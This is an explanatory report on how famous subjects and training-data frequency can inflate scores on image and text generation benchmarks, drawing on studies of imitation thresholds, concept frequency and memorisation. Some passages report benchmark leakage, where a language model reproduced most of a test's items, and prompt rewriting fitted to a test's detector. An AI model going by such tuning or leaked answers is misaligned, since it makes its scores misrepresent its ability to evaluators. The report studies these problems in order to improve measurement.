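# How famous subjects can inflate scores on tests of generative AI

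## What these tests measure and why the choice of subject matters

A generative benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a scoring method for comparing AI models that produce images, video or text. A prompt is a written request, such as "a brown dog and a black cat" for a picture or the opening lines of a story for a text. Every model responds to the same prompts, a judge (a person or another model) scores the outputs, and each model's scores are averaged. Developers publish these averages in their release reports.

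Many prompts concern famous subjects, such as a character from Harry Potter or a scene from a well-known film. Subject familiarity is the amount of material about a prompt's subject in the model's training data, and it is likely to be very high for famous subjects. A model may do well on a famous subject and worse on an obscure one of equal difficulty. In this report, inflation means this difference, the part of a score that comes from subject familiarity and would disappear on unfamiliar subjects.

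### How a generator learns a subject

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions. *Z-Image* (Z-Image Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes a typical method. Each training picture x₁ is blended with random noise x₀ to give xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean picture). The model receives the blend, t and the caption, and predicts x₁ − x₀, the change that leads from the noise to the picture. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the squared error of that prediction across the whole collection. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise alone and follows its predictions in small steps, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

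The model therefore learns to use a caption only as far as it helps predict the picture. If thousands of captions contain the name Gandalf, and most of their pictures show a grey beard, a pointed hat and a staff, the model lowers its error by predicting those features whenever the name occurs. A name that occurs in only three captions gives the model far fewer examples to learn from. The training frequency of a subject or relation is the number of training examples that contain it.

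Much depends on whether the captions contain the names. Text that accompanies pictures on the web is often short or wrong, so developers now have another model write the captions. *Lens* (Microsoft's Lens Team, 2026) describes training on 800 million pictures with machine-written captions of about 109 words each. Some developers take particular care over names. The captions described in *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) have a separate field for specific characters, landmarks, brands and artworks, which a dedicated program identifies. The captioning model in *Z-Image* writes "West Lake, Hangzhou" rather than "a lake" because its developers want the generator to draw named things correctly.

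Text generators learn without captions, by predicting the next word or part of a word in a very large collection of documents. For a famous novel, those documents can include reviews, plot summaries, forum arguments and fan fiction as well as the book.

A trained model can produce a good output by recall, which means closely or exactly reproducing a particular image or passage from its training data. It can also produce one by composition, which means combining known parts into an arrangement that was not in the training data. People often cannot tell from the output alone which process the model used.

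### How a benchmark turns outputs into a number

One common method is a checklist. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) breaks each prompt into small parts called atoms. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven: two counts, two objects, a colour, a material and a spatial relation. A picture passes only if every atom is right, and the best of the eight models in that study passed on 35.8% of prompts.

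Other benchmarks grade quality as well as correctness. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 prompts and a judge model that marks each picture on up to 56 facets, from anatomy to storytelling. Each facet gets a fail, pass or excel, worth 0, 60 or 100 points, and the benchmark averages these points through three levels into what its developers call "a single headline metric for model comparison". They trained the judge on more than 130,000 pictures scored by art-school graduates, and its ranking of 18 image models agrees closely with that of human experts (a rank correlation of 0.92 on Chinese prompts). The averaging does not account for how often a subject appeared in any model's training data.

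An automated judge's accuracy also depends on what it saw in training. The original GenEval, a widely used set of 553 prompts about everyday objects, relies on an object detector trained on a standard photo collection. Those photos usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them, and the detector missed the table in a picture by a newer model. Kamath and colleagues gathered over 23,000 human annotations and found that GenEval gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image a score of 75.4, while people gave it 93.1. Familiarity could also make a judge too lenient. If it learned Gandalf from the same film stills as the generator, it might pass a mediocre image of him more readily than an equally mediocre image of an unfamiliar character.

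### A famous scene and an obscure one

In *The Lord of the Rings* the wizard Gandalf bars a narrow stone bridge against the Balrog, a demon of shadow and flame. Artists have painted the scene many times, and stills from the 2001 film have circulated for more than two decades. A benchmark might include this prompt:

> Gandalf, an old wizard with a grey beard and a pointed hat, stands on a narrow stone bridge over a chasm and raises his staff against the Balrog, a horned giant wreathed in fire.

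Now suppose a novel that nobody has illustrated or filmed, with a scene of the same shape:

> Oda Merrin, an old ferrywoman with a white braid and a straw hat, stands on a narrow rope bridge over a gorge and raises her oar against the Tarrow, an antlered giant wreathed in smoke.

These are matched prompts. They have a similar structure and, as far as the author can manage, similar difficulty, but their subjects differ in familiarity. Each has two figures, one action and one setting, and their checklists would be equally long. Equal difficulty is harder to guarantee than equally long checklists because smoke, for example, may be harder to draw than fire.

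Both prompts describe their figures as well as naming them, because a model may not know the names. *Z-Image* gives the example of "squirrel fish", a Chinese dish that a model may draw as a squirrel combined with a fish if it has not learned the name. Similarly, "Oda Merrin fights the Tarrow" alone would leave out information that drawing skill could not supply. With the full description, the text contains everything on the checklist, and both prompts give the model the same kind of information.

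The Gandalf prompt is still easier because a model could satisfy most of it by recalling an image from a film, whereas it would have to compose an image of the ferrywoman. If a model scored 80 on many prompts like the Gandalf one and 65 on well-matched prompts like the ferrywoman one, its inflation would be 15 points.

### Three things that go by the name of contamination

Researchers use "contamination" for several ways in which training can spoil a test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) begins with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. An examiner who sees only the scores cannot tell which student is which. For generative benchmarks, it helps to separate item leakage, tuning and subject familiarity, because a remedy for one may not fix another.

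Item leakage means that the test's own prompts or answers appear in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a case in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a language model from the Chinese company Baidu. After solving one problem from the programming test HumanEval, the model wrote out the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original. Across many such runs, it reproduced 96% of the test. Marking every leaked item wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among four models. A picture prompt has no answer key, so the nearest equivalent would be a training example that pairs the exact Gandalf prompt with a picture that satisfies it.

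A developer who has read a public benchmark can tune a system to it without leaked items, either by training on similar material or by fitting the system to how the test is scored. *Lens* openly does the second by having a language model rewrite GenEval prompts before its generator receives them. The rewriting instructions describe how GenEval's detector works and call for large, unobstructed, well-separated objects on an uncluttered background. Training on similar material can come close to leakage. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that a public training set, BLIP3o-60k, contains 7,000 text-image pairs that nearly duplicate GenEval's sentence templates.

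Some people also suspect AI labs of tuning their models for the programmer Simon Willison's informal test, which asks each new language model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that a lab that did this would get caught, because anyone can test its model with other creatures and vehicles. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, tested seven models on 48 combinations of eight animals and six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd. After an adjustment for the difficulty of each combination, no model showed a statistically significant advantage on it. The experiment was small and would have missed a boost of less than about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. It also would have missed the effect of general training in drawing animals on vehicles, which raises scores on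 every combination.

Subject familiarity can affect a score even when no test item has leaked and no developer has tuned a model to the test. Suppose a benchmark author writes a prompt today asking for Gandalf on the bridge, seen from the bottom of the chasm, holding a red umbrella instead of a staff. The author keeps it on one computer and runs it once. The prompt was written after the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data, so item leakage is impossible. No developer has seen the prompt, so nobody has tuned a model to it. But the beard, the hat, the bridge and the Balrog may appear together thousands of times in the training data. Only the umbrella and the viewpoint are new. If eight of the ten checklist entries concern the familiar details, familiarity can still affect most of the score.

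Keeping a test secret therefore does not rule out contamination. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five types and argue that a private test set prevents only the direct type, in which the items themselves enter the training data. The Gandalf case comes closest to their "derivative" type, in which the items are private but are based on public material. Their example is a confidential medical test built from published case reports.

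Tests on text have a similar problem. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a detector that gives scores near 100% to datasets used in training, but up to 60% to some that were not. One of these unused datasets, Colonial Memories, resembles the large book collections the models had trained on.

Using new prompts does not rule out familiar subjects either. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes 14,845 existing picture descriptions apart and recombines the pieces, which gives about a trillion possible prompts. This protects well against memorised prompts and tuning to a fixed list, but the procedure selects subjects for visual clarity and does not check how common they are in training data.

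### The argument in four steps

The worry about famous subjects comes down to a chain of claims:

1. Prominent subjects have more training examples than obscure ones.
2. More training examples of a subject lead to better outputs on that subject.
3. The gain does not carry over to other subjects.
4. People nevertheless read the score as a measure of general ability.

All four have to hold for a high score on Gandalf to mislead anyone about the ferrywoman, and each can fail.

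Famous subjects may not have many training examples, because developers edit their data. *Lens* discards near-duplicate pictures, so a hundred copies of one picture may be reduced to a single example, though paintings of the same scene by different artists would remain. *Z-Image* rebalances its data across concepts, but it also gives more weight to concepts that users often request, which probably favours famous ones. Some famous subjects also have few pictures to begin with, such as a philosopher who is a household name but almost never appears in drawings.

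Extra training pictures may also stop helping. After the first hundred pictures of Gandalf, more could add nothing, or they could tie his name so closely to one pose that the model ignores the red umbrella in the prompt. Fame can even lower a score, because many image services have guardrails meant to block protected characters and real people, and a refusal earns no marks for drawing. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) tests such guardrails on 201 celebrities, characters and logos, including Superman and Mickey Mouse.

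The claim that the gain doesn't carry over to other subjects is the least obvious of the four. Pictures of Gandalf also show an old face, a long robe and a figure on a bridge, and what a model learns from them about beards and firelight might help it depict the ferrywoman just as much. If everything it learned transferred, scores would not be inflated, however many film stills the training data contained.

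Some benchmarks are not meant to measure general ability. *Unify-Agent* (2026) introduces FactIP, which tests whether models can accurately draw real and often little-known subjects, so knowledge of the subject is a fair part of what it measures. Inflation does not always change rankings either. If familiarity adds 15 points to every model's score, the order stays the same. It changes only if some models gain more from famous subjects than others.

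## How training frequency affects what a model can draw

The first two steps of the argument are that prominent subjects have more training examples than obscure ones, and that more examples lead to better outputs. Testing these claims requires counting the examples, but most developers keep their training data private. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators first released in 2022, are an exception because they were trained on LAION, a public list of billions of web images and their accompanying text. Researchers who count training examples have therefore mostly studied these older models, which draw much worse than current ones.

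### Counting the examples of a subject

The obvious way to count a subject's training images is to search the captions for its name. This can overcount, because a caption may name something the picture does not show. For example, a caption containing "Van Gogh" may belong to a photograph of a museum entrance. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, searched LAION for hundreds of people and painters, and found the named person or style in only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned it.

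Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted the examples in which a concept appeared in both the caption and the picture. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests: object classes such as "goldfish", actions such as "brushing teeth", and nouns from picture prompts. They used an index to find the captions that contained each word or, for a phrase, all of its words. A tagging program then marked which of the concepts appeared in each picture. They did this for five public collections, which ranged from about 3 million to about 400 million examples.

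The counts are very uneven, and more than two-thirds of the concepts have almost negligible frequencies for the size of the collection. The concept counts of any two collections have a correlation between 0.63 and 0.97, although their makers filtered the collections in quite different ways. A subject that is rare in one public collection is therefore probably rare in other collections taken from the web, including private ones.

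The number of training images varies enormously between named people. Verma and colleagues estimate that the English-language part of LAION, which has 2.3 billion examples, contains 3 images of the jazz singer Samara Joy, 3,276 of the actor James Garner, 37,027 of Cate Blanchett and 362,388 of Donald Trump. Claude Monet has 95,682, while some minor painters have none. The first step of the argument therefore looks sound for people and painters.

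Searching by name can also undercount a subject's images. The actor Thandiwe Newton has only 172 images under that spelling, but she worked for years as Thandie Newton, and that spelling adds 12,177. The same list of celebrities includes "Christiano Ronaldo", a misspelling of the footballer's first name, with 980 images, presumably a small fraction of his real total. A benchmark author who looked up only one spelling could easily mistake a very famous subject for a rare one.

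### The log-linear trend

Udandarao and colleagues then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were CLIP models, which match pictures with text. The other 24 were image generators, and each drew four pictures for every prompt in eight prompt sets. Automated scorers rated the pictures on how well they matched the prompts and how attractive they were. The researchers grouped concepts of similar frequency, averaged the scores in each group, and plotted the averages against frequency on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase.

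The averages fell close to a straight line. In symbols, if n is the number of training examples of a concept, then

score ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

where a and b are constants that differ between models and tests. Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same amount, b, to the score. With invented values of a = 5 and b = 15, the scores would be as follows:

| Training examples | Score | Extra examples needed for the last 15 points |
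|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | – |
| 100 | 35 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 65 | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 90,000 |

On these numbers, another thousand pictures would raise a subject's score by about 30 points if it had only 10 to begin with, but by less than a tenth of a point if it already had 100,000. The difference between two subjects' scores depends on the ratio of their frequencies, so a subject with 100,000 examples would score 45 points more than one with 100, but only 4.5 points more than one with 50,000. If every subject in a benchmark is famous, its author could see almost no relationship between frequency and score, and wrongly conclude that familiarity does not matter.

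The formula cannot hold at the extremes. It has no value for a subject with no examples, such as the invented ferrywoman Oda Merrin, and it would predict scores above the maximum for a sufficiently common subject. Some of Udandarao and colleagues' plots also dip slightly for the most frequent concepts.

The results for generators need more caution than those for CLIP models. The main generator plots use the automated attractiveness score, and an attractive picture of the wrong subject could score well. The trend was slightly weaker for generators, which the researchers attribute to the high frequency of most of the concepts they tested. The trends were inconsistent in human ratings from an earlier evaluation project.

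They therefore ran a small study on named people, who are closer to famous characters. They took 50,000 people from Wikidata, a public database, and found about 10,000 of their names in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION chosen for attractive pictures. From these they sampled 360 people across the range of frequencies and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a "headshot of" each. Six volunteers compared the results with real photographs and scored whether each picture accurately depicted the person, with 1 point for yes, 0.5 for somewhat and 0 for no. Each volunteer judged 72 pictures, and three people judged each of 36 pictures to check consistency. Accuracy again rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency. The volunteers rightly judged likeness rather than beauty, but the study was small and covered only one model.

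Experiments with CLIP models suggest that subject familiarity can matter without item leakage, in which the training data holds test pictures or near-copies of them. Udandarao and colleagues took a training collection of 200 million examples and removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets. A model trained on the rest was considerably less accurate overall, but its accuracy still rose with frequency in the same log-linear way. The trend also appeared in CLIP models trained entirely on synthetic pictures and captions. These experiments tested recognition, and a generator might behave differently.

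### How many pictures a likeness takes

Verma and colleagues looked for the point at which a subject becomes familiar enough for a model to draw it recognisably, which a log-linear trend does not identify. They call this point the imitation threshold. The ideal experiment would be to train many copies of one model, each with a different number of Van Gogh paintings, and find the smallest number that produced his style. They estimated that this would cost around $10 million if the numbers ran up to 100,000. Instead, they compared different people and painters within an existing model. They assumed that if the model had learned one painter from 300 images, it would have learned any other painter roughly as well from the same number.

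Their method has three steps:

1. Count the images of each person or style. A search of the captions supplies candidates, and a classifier with up to ten reference pictures discards those that do not show the subject.
2. Generate 1,000 pictures per subject, from five prompts such as "a painting in the style of X", and measure their similarity to the ten closest training images. For faces this uses a program built to tell people apart, and for paintings one built to tell styles apart.
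3. Sort the subjects by frequency and apply a standard statistical algorithm that finds where the average of a sequence changes sharply. The first such change is the threshold.

The study tested three versions of Stable Diffusion and an earlier model, Latent Diffusion, on four sets of 400 subjects each: celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical styles | Modern styles |
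|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Diffusion | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

Verma and colleagues summarise this as 200 to 700 images. An earlier version of their paper, which covered only the three Stable Diffusion models, gave 200 to 600. Some individual estimates changed much more than the range did. For classical styles on Stable Diffusion 1.1, the threshold rose from 112 to 304 images. The exact figures evidently depend a good deal on the details of the method, so the order of magnitude is more trustworthy.

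Two checks support that order of magnitude. In the first, 15 people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of them above the threshold and half below, and the threshold correctly predicted whether the raters saw a likeness in 82.5% of cases. When one expert rated 20 art styles, the figure was 95%. In the second, the researchers trained a finished model further on subjects it had not seen before. It needed about 250 images of each, which is within the range of the other estimates. The second check is stronger because the researchers controlled the number of images.

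A threshold and a log-linear trend are probably compatible descriptions of similar data. In the celebrity results, similarity stays near zero at the lowest image counts, climbs after a few hundred images, and is highest among the most photographed people. An algorithm that looks for sudden changes can find one even when the rise is fairly gradual. It is safest to read the threshold as the region where a recognisable likeness begins, and similarity can still improve above it.

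How well a model draws someone depends on the kind of training pictures as well as their number. Cacee Cobb, an American television personality, has 706 images, well above the threshold, but Stable Diffusion 1.1 draws her poorly. She appears alone in only six of them. When several people share a picture, the caption does little to show which name belongs to which face. This may also explain why politicians have lower thresholds than celebrities. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians appear alone in about twice as many pictures as celebrities do.

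A threshold of 399 images in a collection of 2.3 billion is about one in six million, so a model can learn to draw a subject that is not widely known. A test author who wants unfamiliar subjects therefore cannot simply replace Gandalf with a character from a moderately successful film.

The study of named people and the threshold study both used prompts that named the subject without describing the subject's appearance. Their results therefore measure whether a model has learned a face, and probably overstate how much familiarity would help with a prompt that describes its subject fully, as the Gandalf and ferrywoman prompts do. An experiment with ordinary words is better suited to testing whether frequency still matters when the prompt contains everything the model needs.

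### Dogs chasing balls and horses riding astronauts

Early image generators could draw an astronaut riding a horse but often failed to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Critics took this as evidence that the models relied on familiar arrangements rather than composing new ones. Lovering and Pavlick (2023) tested that explanation on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*.

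The researchers used a language-analysis program to search about 1.37 billion LAION captions for triads of a subject, a verb and an object, such as dog–chase–ball. They chose 769 triads that someone could draw, with a wide range of frequencies and many reversed pairs. The model drew one picture for each triad from a prompt of the form "A photograph of a dog chasing a ball". Five people rated how well each picture matched its prompt, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

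They then fitted a multiple regression to estimate how much the rating changes with each count when the other counts stay the same. The counts included how often the requested triad appeared in training, how often the reversed triad appeared, and how often each word appeared in each role elsewhere. Every count c entered the regression as log₁₀(c + 1), so a triad that never appeared has the value 0, one that appeared 9 times has 1, and one that appeared 99 times has 2.

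The clearest test uses about 150 prompts whose reversal never appeared in the captions and so cannot interfere. If dog–chase–ball is in this group, ball–chase–dog has a count of zero. For these prompts, the coefficient for the requested triad was +0.31, which means a triad seen 99 times would on average be rated 0.31 higher than one seen 9 times. That is more than a full step on the five-answer scale. Among the 26 prompts whose triads appeared more than 100 times, 18 had an average rating above 0.75, the value of "agree".

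This is better evidence for the second step of the argument than the results on named people, because everyone knows what dogs and balls look like and the prompt leaves nothing out. The model had presumably seen thousands of pictures of each, but it still did better when it had seen them in the requested arrangement. The kind of failure also changed with frequency. Most of the failures shown for rare triads contained only the subject or only the object. In the failures on common triads, the subject was always there and usually the object too, but the model tended to replace the requested action with a more usual one.

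The effect of the reversed triad is less straightforward. The researchers split the prompts according to which of the two orders appeared in training:

| Prompts | Effect of the requested order | Effect of the reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Only the requested order appeared | +0.31 | – |
| Only the reversed order appeared | – | −0.06 (p = 0.38) |
| Both appeared, requested order more common | +0.25 | −0.40 |
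| Both appeared, requested order less common | +0.14 | −0.11 (p = 0.11) |

The "horse riding astronaut" explanation predicts a strong negative effect in the second row. If the training data had no pictures of a horse riding an astronaut, every extra picture of an astronaut on a horse should make the model more likely to draw that instead. The estimated effect was only −0.06, with p = 0.38. If there were no real effect, one at least this large would appear by chance about 38% of the time. The pictures in this group were mostly poor, but the frequency of the reversed triad did not explain which ones were worst.

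The roles of the individual words explained more. For these prompts, a tenfold increase in how often the requested subject appeared as an *object* in other captions lowered the rating by 0.19. By this account, the model draws "a ball chasing a dog" badly because balls are nearly always the thing someone chases, throws or kicks, whatever the dog is doing. Likewise, a horse is normally the thing someone rides.

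Lovering and Pavlick conclude that common relations hurt their reversals, and their regression on the full dataset supports this. But the strongest evidence, the −0.40 in the third row, comes from requests for the *more* common order, which models handle worse when the less common order is also fairly frequent. For the harder requests in the fourth row, the effect is smaller and not statistically significant. Common relations can therefore hurt their reversals, but these data do not establish that this is why models fail to draw a horse riding an astronaut.

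The experiment was also limited to one model and one picture per prompt. The program found triads in only about a tenth of the captions, and when the researchers checked 100 of those by hand, 36 should not have counted. Frequency in the training data may also not be the cause of the effect. The web has many pictures of dogs chasing balls because dogs often chase balls, and a common event may be easier to draw, or easier for a rater to recognise, for reasons unrelated to training. Changing the number of training examples directly, as Verma and colleagues did in their further-training check, would separate these explanations.

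Models also drew some rare triads well. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a model might draw a hound chewing a stick correctly because it was trained on many images of dogs biting bones. They did not test this, but if it is right, the gain from a common relation partly carries over to similar ones. That would weaken the third step of the argument, that the gain stays with the familiar subject.

The experiment suggests that a subject's fame can lower a prompt's score as well as raise it. Suppose a benchmark asks for the Balrog standing on the bridge and raising a staff against Gandalf. The model has probably seen Gandalf with the staff many times and the Balrog with it hardly ever, so it may draw the usual scene and fail the checklist entries for who holds what. "The Tarrow raises an oar against Oda Merrin" also reverses the roles in its scene, but the model has no familiar version of that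 scene to draw instead. The famous prompt might gain points for the beard and the hat and lose them for the staff. Inflation on such a prompt could be small or even negative, and an average over many prompts might hide both effects. This reasoning extends the result from ordinary nouns to characters, which Lovering and Pavlick did not study.

### Evidence that frequency explains little

Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, found a much weaker link. WordNet is a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific, so that "lizard" sits under "reptile". They prompted five generators with general terms from the tree, such as "An image of a reptile", and generated 32 pictures for each term. An image classifier then estimated the probability that each picture showed something under that term.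 They also counted how often each term occurred in the captions of three large collections and calculated the rank correlation between the counts and the scores. A value of 1 would mean that more frequent terms always scored higher, and 0 would mean no such tendency.

The highest correlation between frequency and correctness was 0.29, for Latent Diffusion. The correlations were between 0.16 and 0.19 for GLIDE, another early model, and between 0.05 and 0.10 for Stable Diffusion 2.0. They were close to zero and not statistically significant for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and an open version of a model called unCLIP. These last two were also the most accurate of the five. The variety of the pictures had similarly low correlations with frequency.

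The pattern across models suggests that better generators depend less on how often a word appeared in their training data, which matters for current benchmarks. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin offer several possible reasons: the stronger models have more capacity, some had extra training on attractive pictures, and much of the knowledge may be in the part of the model that processes the prompt. That part often comes from a separate model with its own training data, which a count of the generator's training captions would miss.

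Part of the disagreement with the log-linear studies comes from how the results are presented. Udandarao and colleagues averaged many concepts of similar frequency before drawing their lines, which smooths out differences between individual concepts. The WordNet correlations include those differences. Both results can be true if frequent concepts do better on average while individual concepts vary widely. Even in Lovering and Pavlick's clearest group, the correlation between frequency and rating was 0.42, so frequency accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. An average gap between famous and obscure subjects is therefore a poor guide to any single prompt, and a benchmark with only a few prompts of each kind could easily miss the gap or exaggerate it.

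The choice of words probably matters too. A model can learn what reptiles look like from pictures labelled "gecko" or "iguana", which don't add to the count for "reptile". Some words also have several meanings, and a caption search counts them all, but the generators had learned only one meaning of "convertible". Named people are different, because pictures of other actors do not show what Cate Blanchett looks like. Frequency should therefore matter most for details that a model cannot work out from anything else it has learned, such as Gandalf's exact face in the films, and less for a grey beard, which thousands of other pictures show.

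### Newer models and fictional characters

These results describe image generators from about 2021 to 2023. The final version of the threshold study was published in December 2025, but the newest generator it tested was Stable Diffusion 2.1. Verma and colleagues warn that the thresholds may not hold for larger models or models with more training data. Developers have since changed the training data too. The long machine-written captions described in *Lens* and *Z-Image* should help with pictures like those of Cacee Cobb, where a short caption doesn't make clear who is who. That could lower the number of examples a model needs. It would also make old counts from web captions a poorer guide to what a new model has learned.

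Some evidence suggests that the gap narrows as models improve. Udandarao and colleagues collected 290 of the rarest concepts in their data, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, into a test called "Let It Wag!". All 40 CLIP models they tested were less accurate on it than on ImageNet, a standard set of common objects, by up to 20 percentage points, but the gap was smaller for larger models. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin also found weaker correlations in better generators, so it is risky to apply a slope from 2023 to a model from 2026. Even a narrower gap may matter when the leading models on a benchmark are only a few points apart.

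When nobody outside a company can count the training examples, researchers have to look for indirect signs that a model is familiar with a subject. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) did this for 300 dishes, garments, buildings and other cultural items from 64 countries. Given only the name "banku", a Ghanaian dumpling, a generator drew a bank, and given the name and "Ghana" it drew a man. It drew a dumpling only when the prompt included the word "dumpling", and a Ghanaian rater said the result looked generic. *CuRe* measures how similar pictures made from an item's name are to pictures made from its category. Higher similarity suggests that the model has learned what kind of thing the name refers to. The similarity was 0.83 for pierogi, the Polish dumplings, and 0.49 for banku.

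The measure is a modest guide to quality. Its rank correlation with people's ratings of how closely the pictures resembled real ones ranged from 0.12 to 0.38, depending on the generator and the program that compared the pictures. It also doesn't show how many examples a model was trained on, because a model might draw banku badly if its training data included few pictures of it, or many with poor captions.

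Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, describe two other ways to detect that a model has not learned a subject. One is to run the same prompt twice and compare the pictures, which should differ more if the model has not learned the subject. The other is to have a second model describe the picture and compare that description with the prompt. They prefer the second method, because two good pictures of a subject the model has learned can differ in colour or layout. Its weakness for this purpose is that the second model must have learned the subject too. If its training included no pictures of banku, it may describe a correct picture as a dumpling, which would wrongly suggest that the generator has not learned banku.

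The studies of named people used real people, so applying their findings to Gandalf takes a further assumption. If he appears in captions about as often as well-known film actors do, he has tens of thousands of images and is far above every threshold in the table. His images would be harder to count than an actor's, though, because "Gandalf" appears in captions for book covers, toys and cats, while captions for some film stills name only Ian McKellen, who played him. Different artists also give him different faces. But a pointed hat and a staff are much easier to reproduce than a face's exact proportions, so a character with a distinctive costume might become recognisable after fewer pictures than a politician does.

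Even an accurate count of a subject's training images would not measure how varied they are. Ten thousand varied paintings of Gandalf and ten thousand copies of one film still would give the same count. A model could learn from the paintings how to draw him in new situations, but from the copies it might learn mainly to reproduce that still.

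## Reproducing famous pictures and books from memory

A model can earn the same score by reproducing a film still of Gandalf as by drawing a new picture of him. Only the new picture shows a skill that would help the model draw an unfamiliar character, such as the ferrywoman Oda Merrin.

### What counts as recall

An output is recall if it meets three conditions:

1. It closely or exactly matches a particular image or passage in the training data.
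2. The match is so long or detailed that a model without that training example would be very unlikely to produce it.
3. The prompt did not supply the matching content.

The second condition is needed because short matches can happen by chance. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a language model whose training data is public. The model was given the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia passages, and its next ten tokens were checked for an exact match with the original. They matched for 7.5% of the passages in its training data, but also for about 1.8% of passages from articles written after its training cutoff. The model could not have memorised the later articles, so about a quarter of the apparent recall may have been ordinary predictability. When the next 50 tokens had to match, the rates were 0.74%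 and 0.04%. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026).

Cooper illustrates the third condition with a chatbot that repeats the opening line of *Harry Potter* after a user types it in and asks for it back, which only copies the prompt. Similarly, the Gandalf prompt includes a grey beard, a pointed hat and a staff, so their presence in a picture is not evidence of recall, but also matching the camera angle, lighting and folds of cloth in a particular still would be.

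A model can draw Gandalf's beard and hat without matching any particular picture, so knowing what a character looks like is different from recall. A model may not need official pictures to learn a character's appearance. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, mention an image model that can draw SpongeBob although its developers trained it on Creative Commons photographs, without the copyrighted cartoon images. The model may have learned what he looks like from photographs of toys or costumes.

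A model can use both recall and composition in one picture. For example, it might reproduce Gandalf's face from a film still but compose the red umbrella and the launderette around him.

### From copying to composing

Requests for pictures vary in how much a model could gain from recall:

| Request | Example | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
| A famous picture, redrawn | The poster of the second Harry Potter film | The model can reproduce that picture |
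| A known character in a known scene | Gandalf bars the bridge against the Balrog | The model can produce this scene, by recall or by composition |
| A known character in a new scene | Gandalf repairs a bicycle in a launderette | The model can separate the character from his usual surroundings |
| A new character in a familiar style | Oda Merrin on her rope bridge, in the style of Monet | The model can draw a figure from a description and apply a style it has learned |

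The Balrog prompt is the hardest to interpret, because the model could produce a correct picture either from memory or by composing a new one. The launderette prompt requires composition, but familiarity still helps with every checklist entry about Gandalf himself, so a high score would not show that the model could draw an unfamiliar character equally well. In the Monet prompt, only the style is familiar, and Verma and colleagues found that a model can learn a style from a few hundred paintings. The entries about Oda Merrin's braid, oar and bridge are therefore the best evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar subjects.

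De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, measured how often image models copy famous works and how often they reinterpret them. They took 767 well-known artworks, album covers, photographs, films and series, and prompted five models with the titles alone. "The Dark Side of the Moon", for instance, usually produces the prism and rainbow of the Pink Floyd album cover rather than a moon. Each model drew ten pictures per title, which the researchers scored in two ways:

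- **Recognition** is the share of the ten pictures that resemble the famous work closely enough to evoke it, according to an automated comparison.
- **Reuse** is calculated only for the recognised pictures. The researchers cut each one into 16 squares and counted the share of squares that closely matched some part of the original.

They then combined the two as recognition × (1 − reuse). If nine of the ten pictures evoked the work and 5% of their squares matched it, the result would be 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

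For artworks, album covers and photographs, the models' average recognition ranged from 40% to 62%, and average reuse from 11% to 28%. For films and series, recognition ranged from 68% to 88% and reuse from 19% to 29%. Most of a typical recognised picture was therefore not a close copy, though reuse varied widely between works. In a check on the still images, the reuse score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings.

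De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic also report that only 12% to 27% of recognised works had a combined score above 0.8, and suggest that true reinterpretation is uncommon. The formma makes reinterpretation look rarer than it is, because a model that evokes a work in six pictures out of ten cannot have a combined score above 0.6, even if it copies nothing. Many works could therefore miss the 0.8 threshold because the model evoked them inconsistently rather than because it copied them.

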